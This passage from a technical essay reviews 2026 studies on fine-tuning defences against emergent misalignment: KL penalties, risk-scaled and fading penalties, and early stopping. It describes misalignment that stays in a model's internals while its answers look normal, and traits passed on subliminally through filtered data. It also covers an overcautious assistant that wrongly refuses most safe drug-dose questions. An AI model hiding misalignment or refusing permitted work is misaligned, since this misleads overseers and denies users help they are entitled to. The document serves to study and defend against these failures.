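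At the optimum of the penalized loss, the gradients from the data and the KL penalty cancel. Removing the penalty leaves only the data gradient, so the model starts to move as soon as training resumes. Misalignment can therefore return even if the penalty had not been hiding it in the model all along.

A better test would be to train both the previously penalized model and a fresh copy of the original assistant without the penalty, and compare how many steps each takes to become misaligned. If the penalized model takes far fewer, it had already learned something that didn't show in its answers. If both take about the same number, the penalty had only postponed the learning.

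There is some evidence that the penalty affects the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four assistants on mathematics and programming and tracked internal features related to traits such as refusal and power-seeking. Changes in these features correlated strongly with changes in behavior, by up to 0.95, and a KL penalty reduced both. In runs without a penalty, some behavior partly recovered late in training while the internal representations kept moving away from the original, so normal answers do not prove that a model has returned to its earlier state.

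Experiments on how quickly models become misaligned and realigned are also easy to misread. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of aligned examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, largely because response lengths differed between the datasets. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could again misalign and realign models in repeated cycles.

A company that controls all fine-tuning of its model can manage this fragility by applying the penalty every time, but nobody can enforce its use once a model's parameters are public.

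### A penalty that rises with the risk

If a fixed coefficient blocks good and bad changes alike, one remedy is to vary it. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use a safety critic that gives each batch of training examples a risk score s between 0 and 1. The score sets the weights of the two parts of the loss:

penalty weight = 0.1 + 0.8s

imitation weight = 1 − penalty weight

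One version of the critic is a simple classifier that takes as input the reference model's internal activations before that model answers a request. The other is a separate language model that evaluates the answers.

They fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 openly harmful requests with compliant answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models complied with 96% to 97% of harmful requests. With the adaptive penalty, they complied with 2% to 9%. But a fixed penalty weight of 0.9 worked about as well on the two models it was tested on, with compliance rates of 9.3% and 6.7%, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive penalty. This is unsurprising, because a good critic should rate nearly all of this data as dangerous.

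A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. The appendix computes the forward KL, and with weights that add up to one, the loss is then lowest when the policy is a plain mixture:

π = imitation weight × distribution of the training answers + penalty weight × π_ref.

If every response in the training data complies and the reference model always refuses, a penalty weight of 0.9 gives a model that complies 10% of the time. The close agreement may be partly luck, since the formula treats each request separately and ignores the model parameters that requests share.

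An adaptive weight should be more useful when most of the data is harmless. Goel and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary instruction data at five proportions, from 1% to 9%. They compared their method with constrained fine-tuning, an earlier method that applies a fixed constraint, strongest on the first few tokens of an answer. The table gives averages over the five models and five proportions.

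| Method | Compliance with harmful requests | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.2% | 71% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 7.4% | 68% |
| Adaptive penalty | 3.9% | 69% |

Both defenses prevented most of the damage with little downside. The difference between them needs checking, because for three of the five models, their published compliance rates differ by exactly 4.00 points in 14 of 15 cases, and independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. The team also tested plain fixed weights only on wholly harmful data, so the experiment can't show how much the adaptation contributes.

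The classifier is also unlikely to detect the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. It reads only the request, and in Kaczér and colleagues' advice datasets the requests were innocent and the harm was in the answers. A judge that reads the answers has a better chance, but the obvious cases had been deliberately filtered out of those datasets.

### A penalty that fades

Timing offers another way to be selective. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, studied traits that pass from one model to another through data that never mentions them. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write number sequences or solve mathematics problems. They then filtered out mentions of the animal and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the remaining output. The student often became more likely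 to name that animal as its favorite.

Their defense applies a forward KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then reduces it steadily to zero. Across five models trained on mathematics solutions, it cut the average rise in the probability of naming the animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Mathematics accuracy rose by an average of 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 points without a penalty. Results varied between models, and for Llama-3-8B the penalty reduced the accuracy gain by 7.3 points.

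A second experiment compared schedules on a trait that is easier to see. The teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and the researchers tested whether a 1.5-billion-parameter student would then answer English questions in French. Before training, the language classifier labelled 5.5% of the student's answers as French, including some false positives, and the student scored 29.3% on mathematics.

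| Penalty schedule | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full in the first pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The constant penalty blocked the French but also much of the mathematics. An early penalty blocked the French almost as well and kept most of the mathematics. The figures for French are averages over all of training, so they understate the late penalty's effect by including the two passes before it began, but its low mathematics accuracy is still a drawback.

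These results are hard to reconcile with Soligo and colleagues' finding, because the student trained for two more passes on the same French solutions with no penalty, and the French did not return. By then the student may have already learned to fit most of the data in another way, so little pressure towards French remained. General misalignment may be different because it is such an easy solution to learn. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify the mechanism, and they could not reliably transmit misalignment through unrelated data, so they have no evidence that a fading penalty would stop it.

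### Stopping early instead

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. If that held here too, developers could stop early and do without a reference model. Schreiber and Goldstein make a good case for stopping early when the data is insecure code. They saved each model every five steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, this version had learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. A version could pass this test while being slightly misaligned, since a small difference may not be statistically significant.

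OpenAI gave no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the experiment used a learning rate of 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Stopping early failed on medical advice, where no model learned 90% of the task before becoming misaligned. On medical data, the KL penalty removed 92% of the misalignment while keeping 69% of the narrow behavior. The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough. Stopping when the validation loss levelled off also failed to prevent the animal preferences in Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments.

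Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are also less optimistic about separating the task from its side effects. In most of their runs, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar loss. Insecure code may be an easier case, because writing it has little to do with the questions researchers use to test for misalignment.

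### When the aligned model is wrong

All of these defenses assume that the assistant's original behavior is worth keeping. Elcock and colleagues tested that assumption more broadly, measuring 15 aspects of alignment, including truthfulness, bias and willingness to accept correction. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and measure improved, 30 got worse and 2 stayed the same.

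Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty in two of the models. The average change shrank from 4.7 percentage points without a penalty to 3.8 with a coefficient of 0.1 and 2.3 with a coefficient of 0.5. They point out that the penalty pulls a model back towards its starting behavior whether the change was harmful or beneficial.

Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses 95% of questions about safe drug doses, and a hospital fine-tunes it on examples that always answer them. By the mixture formula, the fine-tuned model would answer about 90% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, but only 14.5% of the time with a weight of 0.9. At the higher weight, the hospital's staff would see nearly as many refusals as before.

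An adaptive penalty could make this worse, because the classifier that sets its strength uses the reference model's activations. If the reference model treats a harmless question about doses as a dangerous request, the classifier may well give the question a high risk score too. The penalty would then be strongest on the examples meant to correct the mistake.
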